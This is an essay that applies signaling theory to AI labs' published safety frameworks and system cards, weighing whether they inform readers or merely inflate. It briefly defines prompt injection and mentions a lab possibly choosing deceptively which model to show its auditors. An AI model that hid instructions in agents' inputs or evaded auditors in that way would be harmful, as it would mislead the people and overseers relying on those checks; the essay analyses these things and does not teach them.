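# Signaling races in AI labs' safety commitments, and whether they inflate without improving safety

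## What labs publish about safety, and what inflation would mean

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published a growing number of documents about the harm their products might do. Some are policies for what the lab will do if a model proves able to help someone build a biological weapon. Others give the results of tests for such abilities, or are long reports released with each new model. Labs publish these documents partly as a signal, an observable action from which outsiders infer something they cannot see, in this case how careful a lab is.

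Outsiders cannot watch a lab train a model or sit in on the decision to release it, so they rely on signals, and a careless lab has good reason to look careful. If labs compete to look the most careful, the result could be a race to the top, in which each strengthens its safety practices to keep up with the rest. It could also be signal inflation, in which labs put more money and effort into their signals but outsiders learn no more from them than before. Many people think this has happened to university degrees, with students spending more to get them and employers learning no more from them than they used to.

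### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) breaks the typical framework into four parts: how the lab identifies the catastrophes its models could cause, how it gathers evidence of what a model can do, which safeguards it considers adequate at each level of ability, and how it makes sure it follows the policy. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

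Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, as the ninth version since September 2023. The policy centers on a table of thresholds. One row concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), control which trusted users may bypass them, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and protect the model from theft. Another column lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy also contained a pause commitment, under which Anthropic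 would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since loosened that commitment.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of OpenAI's newest model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions drawn from research and laboratory work, the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio tested the model with the biological classifiers switched off and excluded the questions it refused, so the score measures what the model knows, which is more than an ordinary user could get out of it. On other knowledge tests, the model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology.

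Labs must use a good deal of judgment to decide whether a score like 61% means a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's tests of its November 2026 models and called the marginal threshold decisions "a function of vibes." He says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then it decides. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he disputed one on whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research enough to cross a threshold.

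The lab reports its decision in a system card (some labs call it a model card), the document it publishes with a model on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but cannot yet replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones. The card also includes some results unfavorable to Anthropic. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

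Danger tests are only part of a modern system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health questions, hallucinations and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The tests that OpenAI's safety framework calls for don't come until chapter ten. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company also issues risk reports every three to six months, separately from its system cards.

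### A short timeline

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own.
- December 2025: Twelve companies have published one, by the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
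- February 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its policy.
- November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discloses a delay in training the company's next model, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

### Who reads them

A lab's own staff are an audience, and perhaps the one labs talk about least. When Anthropic (2026) looked back on its policy in February, the first purpose it listed was to make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that a large and growing organization would treat them as urgent. Next, it hoped rival labs would copy the idea, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

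Governments also read these documents, and some now require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. New York and the European Union have similar rules.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. Despite that headline, the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more. A share price can move for many reasons, so this one episode is weak evidence that investors reward caution, though it does count against the idea that they always punish it.

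Customers have narrower interests. A company that lets an AI agent read its email will want to know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and system cards now report tests for it. Recruits' interests are harder to observe. Plausibly, a researcher with several offers favors the lab that seems more responsible, and labs write partly with that researcher in mind.

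These groups want to know different things, so a page can be useful to one and uninformative to another. A framework can also change what a lab's staff do even if nobody outside the lab learns anything from it.

### Credential inflation and its parallel

Suppose a firm hires for an office job that a capable school leaver could do. When one applicant in ten has a bachelor's degree, the firm can use the degree to shorten its pile of applications. Years later six in ten have one. The degree no longer shortens the pile by much, so the firm starts asking for a master's, though the work at the desk is the same as before. Each applicant who stays on at university is acting sensibly, since anyone who stops early drops to the bottom of the pile. But when they all stay on, their order is roughly what it was, and each of them has paid for extra years of study. (Whether the degree picked out better workers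 in the first place depends on who found it hard to get, a condition that the formal signaling model makes exact.)

For AI labs, the charge of inflation consists of three claims:

- Cost: labs spend more than they used to on safety documents and the testing behind them, whether in staff time, computing or delayed releases.
- Information: a reader trying to tell a careful lab from a careless one learns no more from today's documents than from earlier ones.
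- Safety: the additional spending has not made serious harm less likely than it would have been without it.

The cost and information claims together amount to signal inflation. If the safety claim is also true, the extra spending is a waste.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and the obvious measurements can mislead. Length, for instance, is a poor guide to effort. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's November 2026 card and the same section in earlier cards, and a lab can reuse text like that with almost no effort. Checking whether the models of 2026 are more dangerous than those of 2023 wouldn't test the safety claim either, because the newer models can do far more and might be more dangerous even if every safeguard had helped. A proper test would compare the 2026 models with the same models built by labs that had published less, which nobody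 can observe directly.

A safety measure can stop distinguishing careful labs from others and still improve safety. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. If every lab did so, having a classifier would no longer show that a lab was more careful than the rest, but it would still be harder to get help with a weapon. A lab could also publish an admission that its security would not stop a foreign intelligence service, which would tell readers a great deal without, by itself, making anyone safer.

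### How much a reader should change their mind

"Information" needs a definition that does not depend on page counts. A natural one is the amount by which a document should change a reader's mind, and the likelihood ratio captures it. Imagine that labs come in two hidden types, careful and careless. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the chance that a careful lab sends it divided by the chance that a careless lab does. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

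odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a lab is careful, which is odds of one to one. The lab then passes a safety test that 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs pass. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become four to one and the reader should now be 80% confident. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless labs, 80 careful and 20 careless ones would pass, so 80% of the labs that pass are careful.

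Now suppose 95 of 100 careful labs and 90 of 100 careless labs pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 95/90, or about 1.06. Of the 185 labs that pass, 95 are careful, so a reader's confidence that a passing lab is careful rises from 50% to about 51%.

| | Selective test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs that pass | 80% | 95% |
| Careless labs that pass | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4 | about 1.06 |
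| Belief that the lab is careful, after a pass | 80% | about 51% |
| Belief that the lab is careful, after a fail | 20% | about 33% |
| Average change in belief | 30 points | 2.5 points |

The bottom row weights each result by how often it occurs. For a reader who starts at 50%, it equals half the gap between the two pass rates. The cost of running a test does not affect this figure, so the easy test would still move the reader's estimate one-twelfth as far even if it were ten times as expensive to run.

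Failing the easy test is much more informative than passing it, since it lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to 33%, but only 15 labs in 200 fail. This helps explain why parts of system cards irritate people who read a lot of them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that many things have to be in a card in case something goes wrong, but look just as one would expect, and that he tries to skip them. Readers learn very little from such pages on the day of release. The pages may still be worth having for the occasional bad result, provided that a lab would publish it.

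Adding more tests helps less when they overlap. Passing ten easy tests would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 63% if, for either type of lab, each result were independent of the others. If the ten all measure much the same thing, a lab that passes one will pass the rest, and the reader's confidence stays near 51%.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the reader is trying to find out. The virology score of 61% is strong evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra knows but almost no evidence of how careful OpenAI is, because a careless lab could train an equally knowledgeable model. Any evidence of care has to come from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's decision to give outside testers access before release.

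Real labs do not divide neatly into two types, and nobody knows the true pass rates. Only a dozen or so companies publish frameworks, which is too few to estimate those rates. Readers can still use the ratio to judge any new chapter or test, by asking whether a careless lab would have found it much harder to publish the same thing.

### Other reasons for documents to grow

Longer and costlier documents are what inflation would produce, but there are at least four other explanations.

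One possible cause is that more capable models need more testing. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, and each of these abilities brought new risks. A card for a model that could only chat would have needed little on prompt injection. If this is the main cause, the new pages should mostly concern new abilities.

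Labs may also be learning what is worth writing down. Anthropic produced an early version of a risk report in May 2025, found it useful for its own understanding as well as for the public, and then made such reports a regular requirement. If so, we would expect revisions to fix particular faults that experience has exposed and to remove some old material.

Labs also publish some safety material because the law requires it. Anthropic now maintains a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and the Opus 5.5 card refers to it alongside the voluntary policy. Labs would have to publish this material even if they had no interest in outdoing one another. It reveals little about which labs are careful, since careless labs must publish it too, though a legal minimum can still make careless labs behave better.

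The remaining possibility is that labs really are competing to be safer. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* argues that public grades could push AI companies to improve their frameworks, because many of them want to be seen as responsible. It also warns of "safety washing", in which a company makes its framework seem better than it is. A lab will publish a longer card whether it matches a rival's stronger safeguard or merely the rival's extra chapter. Telling these cases apart takes evidence of what the labs did, and so far much of that evidence comes from the labs themselves, including Anthropic's statement that its framework led it to build better classifiers.

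## When a safety commitment tells outsiders something

A careless lab can read its rivals' frameworks and write a similar one. If it does, readers can't use the frameworks to tell careless labs from careful ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such copying stops being worthwhile. The paper is about education, but most of its argument also applies to labs.

### Spence's model, with labs in place of workers

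In Spence's example, an employer faces two groups of workers, one twice as productive as the other, and cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not affect a worker's output, but it costs the productive group half as much, counting effort as well as money. The employer offers wages based on education, workers decide how much education to get, and the employer then learns how productive the new hires are. Spence calls this an equilibrium when the results keep confirming what the employer already believed.

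Suppose a lab's reputation for care is worth 100, in customers, recruits and patience from regulators, and one for carelessness is worth nothing. When outsiders are unsure, the lab's reputation is worth 100 times the probability they assign to its being careful. A unit of signal, meaning some fixed amount of testing and documentation, costs a careful lab 1 and a careless lab 2. The difference is plausible if the careful lab already runs the tests and keeps the records, while the careless lab has to start from nothing. As in Spence's example, the signal itself doesn't make any model safer.

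Suppose outsiders believe that any lab publishing at least 60 units is careful and any lab publishing fewer is careless. Publishing 30 units would then gain a lab nothing, and publishing 80 would gain it no more than publishing 60, so each lab chooses between none and 60. The careless lab would have to spend 120 to gain 100, so it publishes nothing. The careful lab spends only 60 for the same gain, so it publishes 60 units and comes out 40 ahead. Outsiders are right about both labs and have no reason to change their rule. Economists call this a separating outcome because the two types behave differently, which lets outsiders tell them apart.

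Any requirement from 50 to 100 units would separate the two types. The careless lab stays out at 50 units or more, because the signal would then cost it at least 100. (At exactly 50 it would break even, and the example assumes that it then stays out.) The careful lab takes part as long as the requirement is no higher than 100 units. At the lowest requirement that works, 50 units, the careful lab spends 50 and keeps 50.

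If outsiders expect 90 units, the careful lab keeps only 10, and outsiders learn the same thing they would have learned at 50. A higher requirement improves the sorting "not one bit," as Spence put it. No lab can lower the requirement alone, because a careful lab that published 50 units when outsiders expected 90 would look careless.

### When even the careful lab loses

Suppose 60% of labs are careful. If no lab signaled, outsiders would give each one a 60% chance of being careful, and each would get a payoff of 60. With the least burdensome signal that careless labs won't copy, careful labs end up with 50 and careless labs with nothing, so both kinds of lab are worse off. A careful lab still can't gain by staying quiet, because outsiders would take it for a careless one.

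At these costs, careful labs benefit from signaling only if fewer than half of all labs are careful. If 30% were careful, each careful lab would get 30 without signaling and 50 with it.

These sums include only the labs' gains and losses. Spence accepts that sorting can be useful to society because it helps match people to suitable jobs. Outsiders who know which labs are careful can buy from them, work for them, or watch the others more closely, and that could easily be worth more than what the careful labs spend. That benefit would not justify requiring 90 units, though, because outsiders learn nothing new from the last 40.

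Both types may also send the same signal, which is called a pooling outcome. In the simplest version nobody publishes anything, but Spence also found a version in which everybody sends a costly signal. Suppose outsiders regard any lab with fewer than 30 units as careless, and give a lab with 30 or more the average 60% chance of being careful. Reaching 30 units costs the careless lab 60 and earns it a reputation worth 60, so it is just willing to publish. The careful lab gets the same reputation at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 30. Both publish, so readers can't tell them apart, and neither lab can stop without being regarded as careless. Spence concluded that the job market can have "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information." A safety framework that every lab needs in order to be taken seriously could work the same way.

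### When signals get cheaper

Labs can use language models to draft chapters, and they can rerun automated tests on their next models. If this halved the cost per unit for both types of lab, to 0.5 and 1, the smallest separating signal would rise from 50 units to 100, and the careful lab would still spend 50. Documents would be twice as long, but this would not be signal inflation, because the careful lab's signal would cost the same as before.

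Now suppose the costs fall to 0.5 for the careful lab and 0.55 for the careless one, whose cost falls further because it had more work to save. Keeping the careless lab out takes about 182 units (100 divided by 0.55), which cost the careful lab about 91 and leave it about 9. The careful lab publishes more than three and a half times as much as it did at the start and spends nearly twice as much, even though each unit is cheaper. This is signal inflation in the strict sense, because readers still learn only which lab is which.

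| Cost per unit (careful lab, careless lab) | Cheapest separating signal | Careful lab spends | Careful lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 units | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 100 units | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | about 182 units | about 91 | about 9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | none | – | – |

The careful lab's spending depends on the ratio between the two costs:

careful lab's spending = 100 × (careful lab's unit cost ÷ careless lab's unit cost)

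As the ratio of the two labs' costs approaches one, the careful lab must use up nearly the whole value of its reputation to distinguish itself. When the costs are equal, any signal worth sending for the careful lab is also worth sending for the careless one, so the only possible outcome is pooling, where both send the same signal. Pooled documents can also grow without becoming informative. At costs of 1 and 2 per unit, the two labs could settle on a shared signal of at most 30 units, while at 0.5 and 0.55 they could settle on as many as 109.

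Prasanna Parasurama, who studies online labor markets with a group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says that generative AI "has completely eroded" the signal a good cover letter used to send. The group ran field experiments in which workers could signal their interest or availability at a small cost. These signals helped employers and applicants find each other, and the matches held up over time. The cost probably works because workers who really want a particular job gain more from signaling. A small cost would not help readers tell careful labs from careless ones if both were equally willing to bear it.

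A signal must also be available in a suitable size. With the original costs of 1 and 2 per unit, suppose a lab can offer only a policy document of 30 units or a year's halt in training of 150. A careless lab would copy the document at a cost of 60, and even a careful lab would refuse the halt, so outsiders couldn't identify the careful lab despite its lower costs. Spence makes the same point about schooling that is available only in large increments.

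### How labs differ from job applicants

The two types of lab in the example value a good reputation equally. In practice, a careless lab may value it more, perhaps because it has more to hide from regulators. If the reputation were worth 250 to the careless lab and 100 to the careful one, the careless lab would meet a requirement of up to 125 units and the careful lab only up to 100, so no requirement could screen out the careless lab without also screening out the careful one.

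In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe this problem between states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state has more to gain from reassuring its rivals than a restrained state does, because it can exploit its advantage later. It will therefore make any reassuring gesture that a restrained state would make. The problem should be milder for labs, which have less at stake than a state preparing to dominate its rivals, but it arises wherever the less trustworthy party has more to gain from being trusted.

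Patell and Guest also note that the standard models treat a sender's type as fixed, while real governments change their personnel and aims. Companies do too, so a promise from 2023 is weaker evidence about a lab that has since changed its leaders or investors, or grown many times larger.

Employers soon learn whether a graduate can do the job, but outsiders get much less feedback about labs. If catastrophes are rare even among careless labs, a careless lab can go for years with the same clean record as a careful one, so mistaken beliefs about which documents indicate care could last a long time.

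Labs are easier to believe than the senders in the markets Spence wrote about because they publish repeatedly. Those markets have many senders, each of whom appears too seldom to build a reputation for reliable signals, while only a few labs publish safety frameworks. A lab that readers catch in a misleading report will have trouble convincing them the next time, so expecting to publish again can give it a reason to report accurately now, provided someone is able to catch misleading reports.

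The assumption that signals do nothing for safety is also easy to relax. Spence points out that if education raises output enough relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, if a safety test saved labs more trouble than it caused, every lab would run it and it might stop working as a signal, though it would still make models safer.

### Promises that cost nothing

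Much of a safety framework consists of statements about what a lab intends, and Spence's model doesn't cover statements that a speaker can make and go back on without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied such statements, known as cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's.

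To see how, suppose a lab's level of care falls between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants to give the lab freedom equal to its care, and the lab wants 0.1 more than that. The lab can't credibly report an exact number, since it would always add a little, but it can credibly say whether its care is below or above 0.3. The regulator then grants 0.15, the average of the lower range, or 0.65, the average of the upper range. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which it gets. Labs with less care prefer 0.15, because 0.65 is more freedom than they want. If labs wanted at least 0.25 more freedom than their care warranted, the regulator would learn nothing from their reports.

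The assumption that a speaker wants to seem only slightly better than it is probably doesn't fit labs. Most would like to look as careful as possible, however careful they are, and in that case careful and careless labs make the same statements. The exceptions are statements where the lab's interests overlap with its audience's. For example, a lab that warns customers which tasks its model does badly is fairly believable, because it would also suffer if they relied on the model and it failed.

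A lab's statements can also be informative if it risks exposure for making false ones. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* proposes a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a lab deceptively chose which model to show its outside auditors. Under such a system, a careless lab would risk more than a careful one by making the same reassuring statement, which is the difference in signaling costs that Spence's model requires.

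### Why silence need not be bad news

If outsiders can check whatever a lab publishes, the lab can withhold a bad result but can't lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, showed that outsiders may then be able to infer the bad result from the lab's silence. Suppose labs have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each must either publish its true score or say nothing. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average of 50, so every lab above 50 would publish. The silent labs would then average 25, so every lab above 25 would publish. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing. If unraveling happened among AI labs, readers could treat any missing result as a bad one.

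The unraveling requires that labs lose nothing by publishing. Brundage explains that they often do lose something, because the information that would show a lab to be harmless may compromise its security, its users' privacy or its intellectual property. Even a modest loss stops the unraveling early. If each lab in the example lost 10 points by publishing, labs scoring below 20 would stay silent, and outsiders could say only that the silent labs averaged 10. If each lost 50 or more, no lab would publish.

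Readers also need to know what a lab could have published. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes how a company can mislead without saying anything untrue, by emphasizing a good result on one measure and omitting poor results on related ones. Readers who don't know about the other tests won't notice the omission. The lab may also have skipped a test because it expected a poor result.

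Omissions are easiest to interpret when readers know the lab has the evidence. If last year's model card reported a test and this year's does not, readers can reasonably ask why. If no lab has published such a test, readers have nothing to compare against, so a lab can leave it out without raising suspicion.

### When the strongest stay quiet

In both Spence's model and the disclosure model, the best senders have the most to show. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To described an exception, countersignaling, in *Too Cool for School?* (2002). Their model has at least three types of sender, and outsiders have some information about the sender besides the signal. Middling senders signal to avoid looking weak. The strongest can rely on that other information to show that they are not weak, so they stay quiet to avoid looking middling.

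Suppose outsiders value a very careful lab at 100, a moderately careful one at 60 and a careless one at 0. They also hear from former employees, who always speak well of the very careful lab, speak well of the moderate lab 40% of the time, and never speak well of the careless lab. Publishing a safety framework lowers the moderate lab's payoff by 10 and the careless lab's by 70. One possible outcome is that only the moderate lab publishes. It gets 60 minus 10, or 50, whereas staying silent would give it a 40% chance of being taken for very careful, worth 40. The very careful lab stays silent and gets 100. The careless lab also stays silent and gets 0, because publishing would leave it with at most 60 minus 70, or −10.

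The assumption about other information is the one that fails for labs. Former employees of AI companies talk, but outsiders can seldom check what they say about safety practices, and a lab could not count on these accounts to distinguish it from a careless one. California also limits labs' ability to stay silent by requiring large developers to publish a framework. A missing or thin document is therefore poor evidence that a lab is confident in its practices.

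### Four kinds of costly signal

Few real commitments are either costless or impose their whole cost up front. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. Its examples come from governments and companies, and include public promises to test models and large investments in testing facilities. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The table applies them to AI labs.

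| Kind of signal | When the lab pays | Example | How a careless lab could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A pause commitment in a safety framework | Rewrite the promise before it applies |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | Staff time and computing for the tests in a system card | Pay, then behave as it likes |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A risk report every three to six months | Keep publishing, but put less work into each report |
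| Reducible cost | At the start, but later conduct can win some of it back | Research to make models easier to interpret | Present ordinary product research as safety work |

One document can combine several kinds of costly signal. The promises in a safety framework tie a lab's hands, the work of writing it is a sunk cost, and a duty to report on it every few months adds installment costs.

Patell and Guest are doubtful about sunk and installment costs. The sender pays these costs whether or not it keeps its commitment, so they don't change its incentives when it is later tempted to break it. A lab that has spent millions on a system card has the same reasons to release the model as before. Such spending can still be informative in the way Spence described, but only if careless labs would find it harder or less worthwhile to pay.

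A promise that binds a lab changes its incentives if breaking the promise would harm the lab more than keeping it. Much of the harm from breaking a public promise is to the lab's reputation, which suffers only if people notice the breach and care about it. A lab can reduce this harm by openly revising its policy before the promise applies. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment, which shows that such promises can change.

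Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, though unfamiliar in practice. In their version, a government puts assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps its word. A lab could do the same with a cash deposit. A careful lab that expected to keep its framework would expect to lose little, while a careless lab would expect to lose the deposit. The deposit would have to be large compared with the profit from breaking the promise, and someone independent would have to decide whether the lab had broken it.

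### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* also compared two signals from the early competition over chatbots. One was the system card OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. According to the report, researchers interested in the model's risks received the card well, but it was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The report attributed this to the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview, built on a model customers were already using, which is presumably why the company saw no need for such detailed safety testing. The launch drew enormous attention and, in the report's view, seemed to push others into cutting corners.

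Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the report's conclusion that, by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to forgo the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to provoke. According to the report, the revenue Anthropic gave up was an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

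The comparison was controversial from the start, partly because Toner sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote it. The Decoder reports that it led to a confrontation between her and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the board briefly dismissed him. Their quarrel has no bearing on whether the comparison was right, but there are better reasons to doubt it.

A young company might delay a product because it lacks computing power or salespeople, or because the product isn't ready. Outsiders see the same late launch in each case, and the lab can later describe it as restraint. To judge the likelihood ratio, a reader would need to know how often a careless lab in Anthropic's position would also have waited.

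Hindsight also makes the sacrifice look bigger. Before ChatGPT, even OpenAI did not expect a chatbot to be such a success, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was. The strength of the signal depends on how much the lab expected to lose when it made the decision. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

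The card gave details of GPT-4's risks, which a delay could never do. The delay instead gave some evidence of how the lab that delayed would behave under competitive pressure, and a card is weak evidence of that. I still think a lab that cared only about winning would be less willing to wait, so the delay deserves some weight, though less than the report gave it.

In April 2026, Anthropic sent both kinds of signal. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Selected technology partners got access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before similar abilities spread. A careless lab could write a long system card more easily than it could give up a public launch. But the restriction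 also benefits Anthropic, since news of a model too dangerous to release advertises its maker's technical skill, and serving selected partners may be good business.

### Signals a careless lab can fake

A signal can be hard to imitate because it is costly or because it is hard to produce unless it is true. Rosenstock calls the ease of sending a signal without the behavior behind it "fakeability" and illustrates it with animals. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which is difficult for a slow or weak animal. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but some harmless frogs have the same colors and get the same protection. The more of these harmless frogs there are, the less likely a bright frog is to be poisonous.

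The two obstacles have much the same effect. Rosenstock points to a mathematical model in which players who have let a partner down can apologize and promise to cooperate in future. Cooperation can survive false apologies if apologizing is costly enough or hard enough to fake, but only if the same players meet repeatedly and some are willing to accept apologies at the risk of being exploited. The need for repeated meetings is another reason to think that the small number of labs and their frequent publications help readers.

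A statement of principles tells outsiders little, because a lab can copy the wording without changing anything it does. A demonstration that outsiders can repeat tells them more, because it is harder to fake. If a lab lets independent testers attack its safeguards and they fail to get through, the safeguards are probably decent, although the lab could have chosen weak testers or given them too little time.

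Rosenstock notes that a safety framework can be useless as a guide to what a company will do even if the employees who wrote it meant every word. The company's managers may face pressures that the writers don't control. Readers who ask only whether the writers seem sincere may therefore trust the company too much.

Vague terms make gradual deception easier. A shopkeeper who sells rice by the "unit" may be able to shrink the unit slightly without being caught, while selling two kilograms as five would soon be noticed. Many capability thresholds depend on words such as "significantly," and a lab could interpret these words a little more generously with each new model without breaking its policy outright. Such shifts would be hard to distinguish from honest changes of judgment.

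Rewarding a reliable signal can weaken it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If careful labs tend to write long chapters on biological risk, length is a useful clue until customers or graders begin to reward it, which gives careless labs a reason to write long chapters too. Rosenstock suggests relying on several kinds of evidence, including signals that arise from a company's ordinary work as well as those it designs for an audience. A log of when a lab's safety staff raised objections, and what happened next, would be harder to fabricate after the fact than a chapter on its safety culture.

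## How competition can raise the cost of a signal and not its content

In Spence's model, outsiders set a standard, and a lab gains nothing by exceeding it. But people also compare labs with one another, which raises the standard whenever a rival does more. Economists and sociologists worked out how this kind of competition can go wrong long before AI labs existed, mostly by studying schools, houses and offices.

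### Goods that depend on rank

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others do. The British economist Fred Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argued that economic growth can't satisfy the desire for such goods. Even a country rich enough to feed everyone better can't put everyone in charge. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) quotes his remark that the value of his education depended partly on "how much the man ahead of me in the job line has." Hirsch also compared the problem to a crowd standing on tiptoe, in which no one sees any better. They all stay on tiptoe because anyone who stopped would see less than before.

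*Priority and Position* proposes as a partial test that a good is positional only if increasing the total supply can't help the people who have least of it unless their rank changes. A reputation as the most careful lab meets this condition because only one lab can have it. A classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons doesn't, because it protects the public however many other labs have one. A single safety document can involve both kinds of good when it describes a useful safeguard and also raises the lab's standing.

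The economist Robert Frank (2005) showed in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that people care about rank more in some things than in others. He asked readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most choose four weeks of vacation when others get six over two weeks when others get one.

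Frank concludes that people buy too much house and take too little vacation, for the same reason that rival countries buy too many weapons. A family that spends less on housing while others don't tends to end up in a neighborhood with worse schools. He also thinks the spending spreads downward, as each group's larger houses change what the group just below considers acceptable. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict, though cheaper mortgages may explain some of that. Similarly, a leading lab's longer system card could change what a smaller lab thinks it has to publish.

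### Degrees that buy less

The sociologist Randall Collins (1979), in *The Credential Society*, treated degrees as a currency that was losing its value. By the 1960s nearly all young Americans finished high school and about half went on to college, so a diploma no longer guaranteed a respectable job and a degree no longer guaranteed an elite one. The "credential price" of jobs, as he called it, had been rising for decades. Each student still benefited from getting as much schooling as possible, but degrees lost value when everyone did the same. Collins expected that as education expanded further, ethnic groups would all get more schooling but stay in the same order.

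He noticed that when the public lost confidence in old credentials, institutions introduced new ones, such as doctorates in accounting for people who wanted business jobs. A lab that introduces a new type of report after readers tire of the old one might be doing the same thing, though it might also have found a better way to explain the risks.

Collins also thought that people eventually stop paying for credentials. College attendance among American men aged 18 and 19 fell from 54% in 1970 to 50% in 1975, and he blamed the rising cost and shrinking payoff of a degree. The end of the military draft, which had given young men a reason to stay enrolled, explains the drop at least as well. His idea still matters for labs, because they might cut back if elaborate safety documents stopped benefiting them. A period of inflation would then end with vaguer documents that took less work to produce.

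### The rat race

Collins believed that people learn most job skills at work, which makes the extra schooling close to useless. George Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, examined effort that is productive but excessive.

In a simple example, law firms can't tell how much each lawyer contributes. Keen lawyers would like to work 50 hours a week and reluctant ones 40. Because partners share the income, everyone wants to join a firm of keen lawyers. Reluctant lawyers would work 50 hours to get in, but not 60, so the keen firm requires 60. A keen lawyer who went back to 50 would look reluctant and lose their place. In *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, Barlevy and Neal (2017) describe this as the standard result, in which the excess hours separate keen workers from reluctant ones and no individual worker has a reason to cut back.

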